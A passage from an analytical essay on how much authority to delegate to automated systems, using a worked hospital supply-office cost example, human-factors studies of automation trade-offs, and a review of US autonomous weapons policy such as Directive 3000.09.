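| By hand | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| System, with a clerk who catches 70% of errors | $2.54 | $6.70 |
| System, with a clerk who catches 20% of errors | $3.94 | $13.70 |
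| System alone | $3.00 | $15.00 |

With the better clerk, the office should let the system fill routine orders under supervision, but fill unfamiliar ones by hand. With the worse clerk, it should stop checking routine orders, because checking them costs $0.94 more per order than leaving them unchecked. The system is equally reliable in both cases, so the difference comes only from the quality of supervision.

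Each error the clerk catches saves $280. Since one routine order in 100 is wrong, checking a routine order is worth the $1.50 it costs only if the clerk catches at least 54% of the errors. For unfamiliar orders, checking is better than not checking if the clerk catches just 11% of the errors, but it is better than filling the order by hand only if the clerk catches more than 75%.

If supervision is poor, the office should first try to improve the checking, since raising the catch rate from 20% to 70% would save $1.40 on every routine order. If that fails, perhaps because errors are too rare to hold anyone's attention, the office has reason to supervise less, because a clerk who nominally checks every order adds cost and gives managers false reassurance.

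If the office dropped the checks entirely, it would also be unable to tell whether the system had become worse. Carefully auditing one order in 20 would cost about $0.08 per order at the same price per check. Over 10,000 routine orders, the auditor would examine 500 and expect about five to contain errors. If the error rate rose to 5%, about 25 of the 500 would contain errors, and even an auditor who caught only 70% of them would notice the change.

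The example also shows that an operator's local knowledge is most valuable when nothing else will catch the system's errors. Suppose a clerk suspects that certain orders are unfamiliar and wants to fill them by hand. If the system otherwise works alone, doing so saves $9 when the clerk is right and wastes $3 when the clerk is wrong, so it is worthwhile if the clerk is right more than a quarter of the time. If the system otherwise works under good supervision, filling the orders by hand saves only $0.70 when the clerk is right and wastes $3.46 when the clerk is wrong, so the clerk must be right about 83% of the time.

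These conclusions depend on how well people do the job themselves. If the clerks get 1% of orders wrong when working by hand, and nobody catches those errors, manual work costs $9 instead of $6. Supervised use is then cheaper for unfamiliar orders as well. An organisation that measures only the machine's errors can't tell which arrangement is better.

These calculations leave out trust, although it affects them. A clerk who trusts the system more may check it less carefully, which lowers the catch rate. If managers then give the system more authority because the clerk trusts it, they are relying on checks that the same trust has weakened.

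### Does more automation make recovery harder?

Delegation may also make people worse at taking over from the system, which the supply office's figures don't measure. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on this question in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked automation by degree, which rises when a system takes over later functions, such as deciding and acting, or does more of any one function. More automation improved performance while the system worked and tended to reduce workload, but it made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed.

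The damage was most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing what to do. People can accept a finished route without thinking about the forecast behind it, whereas they will notice a strange forecast if they have to choose the route themselves.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system fails. Suppose further automation saves $0.50 per task but leaves operators so out of practice that each breakdown costs $400 more. The office then saves money only if breakdowns happen less than once in 800 tasks.

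Most of the evidence came from laboratory tasks, however. In a more realistic study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) did not find the trade-off in the performance of licensed nuclear plant operators who worked at different degrees of automation in a full-scale control room simulator. Trained crews have procedures, colleagues and many instruments to help them keep track of a plant, whereas a student in a laboratory may have only the automation and a few gauges.

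Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the trade-off. They argued, in part, that a study can't show whether the benefits of more automation come with worse recovery unless the automation has some effect on normal work. Simulator studies with professionals are also small because licensed operators are scarce, so they can miss real effects. Still, the disagreement is a good reason not to apply the laboratory result to every workplace. An organisation planning to give a system more authority should test in a simulator whether its own operators can recover when the system fails.

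### Reversible and irreversible actions

A system can safely have more authority over reversible actions. In the supply office, suppose the wards can return wrong items cheaply, so that an error the clerk misses costs $40 instead of $300. Letting the system work alone then costs $0.40 per routine order and $2 per unfamiliar one, and checking either kind costs more than it saves.

But an undo option helps only if someone notices the error in time. If ward staff notice half of the missed errors, and the rest cost $300 each, a missed error costs $170 on average. The system alone then costs $8.50 per unfamiliar order, while the system with the better clerk costs $4.75. Routine orders would still be cheapest without checks, at $1.70 each.

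You and Zhou (2026), in *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, compared three versions of a prototype that recognises medicines and records when someone has taken them. The versions differed in how much control users kept. One asked for confirmation before making a record, another made the record but offered an undo button, and the third did everything automatically. The 53 participants found that the automatic version interrupted them less, but they rated it lower for trust, autonomy, transparency, dignity and satisfaction.

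The automatic version started the recognition itself and had no routine undo, and either difference from the undo version could explain the low ratings. The study measured opinions rather than mistakes, so it shows what people accept but doesn't establish what is safe. The undo button only corrected the record, so it couldn't help once someone had swallowed a pill.

You and Zhou suggest choosing the form of control by how routine a task is and how serious an error would be. On routine tasks, a system could act with clear feedback if the consequences are minor, and with an immediate undo or review if they are serious. On unusual tasks, it should offer a review or explanation if the consequences are minor, and ask for confirmation if they are serious. This fits the supply office's results, where unfamiliar orders needed more human involvement. The scheme should also consider reversibility separately,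 since a serious error that someone can fully undo may need less protection than a moderate one that nobody can.

### Time pressure and shifting control

When there is little time, it may be right to give a system authority even if it makes more mistakes than a careful person would. If some of the hospital's unfamiliar orders are urgent, and clerks filling them by hand are too late one time in ten, at a cost of $300 each time, manual work costs an average of $36 per order. The system alone still costs $15, so the office should let it act even though it gets one order in 20 wrong. Automatic missile defence is based on the same reasoning. But automatic control is only the better of two bad options, and a faster way for people to do the job, or more warning, might be better than both.

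Time pressure can also make a right of veto meaningless. If a system gives its operator 10 seconds to object but the operator needs 30 to understand the situation, the system is nominally at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale but effectively at level 7. Designers who rely on a veto should therefore measure how long operators need to make a good decision, as well as how quickly they can press the button.

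In adaptive automation, the amount of control delegated to the system changes with conditions such as the operator's workload, the weather or a sudden threat. The F-16's collision-avoidance system is an example. Short periods of manual control can also improve monitoring, as they did in Parasuraman's cockpit experiments.

Either the system or the operator can switch control between them. Automatic switching works even if the operator is unconscious or too busy, but it can surprise people. Manual switching avoids the surprise but gives the operator another task when they have the least time for it. In both cases, everyone involved has to know who is in control. The officer's order that led to the loss of the F/A-18 would have been harmless if Patriot had been in its other mode.

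The hospital could instead agree on the conditions beforehand. The drone might land itself in winds below 20 km/h and wait for the technician in winds above 30 km/h. Between those speeds, whoever had control would keep it, so that it would not pass back and forth with every gust. The hospital would use evidence to set the limits, and the technician could still intervene earlier. This works only for conditions that the drone can measure, so snow would still be a problem for a drone without a snow sensor.

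### What US military policy requires

US policy on autonomous weapons bases authority on tests, training and official approval, not on operators' trust alone. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the main document, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The requirements described here come from the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

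The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It is operator-supervised if the operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force with any of these weapons.

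Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before any unit receives them for operational use. Before the second approval, the officials must verify, among other things, that:

- tests have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it;
- operators and commanders have training that helps them understand what the weapon can and can't do;
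- trained operators can easily understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off;
- someone will monitor changes in the weapon's environment, data and use that could cause failures;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways; and
- lawyers have completed a legal review.

The tests must meet a standard that reflects the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Similarly, in the supply office, the sensible amount of authority depends partly on how much harm a missed error could do. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, which leaves the reviewers to decide what is acceptable.

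Approval covers only the weapon and the uses the officials reviewed. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to put it outside the earlier approval. This sensibly guards against relying on an old record in new conditions. A weapon must also end an engagement or ask the operator for more input if it can't finish within the time and area the commander intended.

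Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. These include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that they target equipment and not people. They must still meet the directive's testing and training requirements. The exemption makes sense where delay would be deadly, but Patriot was doing this kind of defensive work when it shot down friendly aircraft. Time pressure justifies delegating more, but it also makes thorough testing beforehand more important, because nobody will have time to correct an error.

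The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The practical effect of the reviews is unclear. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through one. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or any that did had received a waiver.

Critics object to the policy's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", as well as its exceptions. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The directive's glossary does not define the phrase. It is flexible enough to cover both a missile defence system and a drone that hunts vehicles, which need different kinds of supervision. But commanders might disagree about whether giving an operator two seconds to veto each of 50 targets is appropriate.

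Other governments use similarly broad terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with the "meaningful human control" that 42 states supported in a joint statement in September 2025. In June 2026, a US Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also make some of the directive's testing rules law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it doesn't specify what the human judgment should involve.

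The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The memorandum's requirements for military AI include reliability, defined as performing without failure under given conditions; robustness, defined as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones; and controllability, defined as the ability to monitor and correct a system. In the supply office, these correspond roughly to the 1% error rate on routine orders, the 5% rate on unfamiliar ones, and the clerk's 70% catch rate. An organisation needs all three figures to decide how much to delegate.

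Analysts also disagree about which systems the update should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the directive should apply to software that selects targets and assigns drones to them, as well as to the drones. In terms of the four functions, people tend to look for autonomy in the machine that acts, but a program elsewhere may make the decision. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, argues for tighter definitions but against a complete overhaul. CSIS's argument seems right for any program that can order an attack without an operator's approval. A program that only recommends targets is harder to classify, because the operator may approve its recommendations after real consideration or by reflex.

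The Pentagon is trying to approve some defences faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems on 28 September 2026 and later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system. Under the memo, officials should give interim or time-limited approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

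Treating delay as a risk is reasonable, since a base without a working defence is also in danger. But interim approval grants authority before all the evidence is in, so it makes sense only if someone keeps collecting evidence afterwards. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this will happen. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Ten officials are too few to represent the whole department, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a system in use, its authority will still rest on old test results, and operators may be the first to discover that those results no longer apply.
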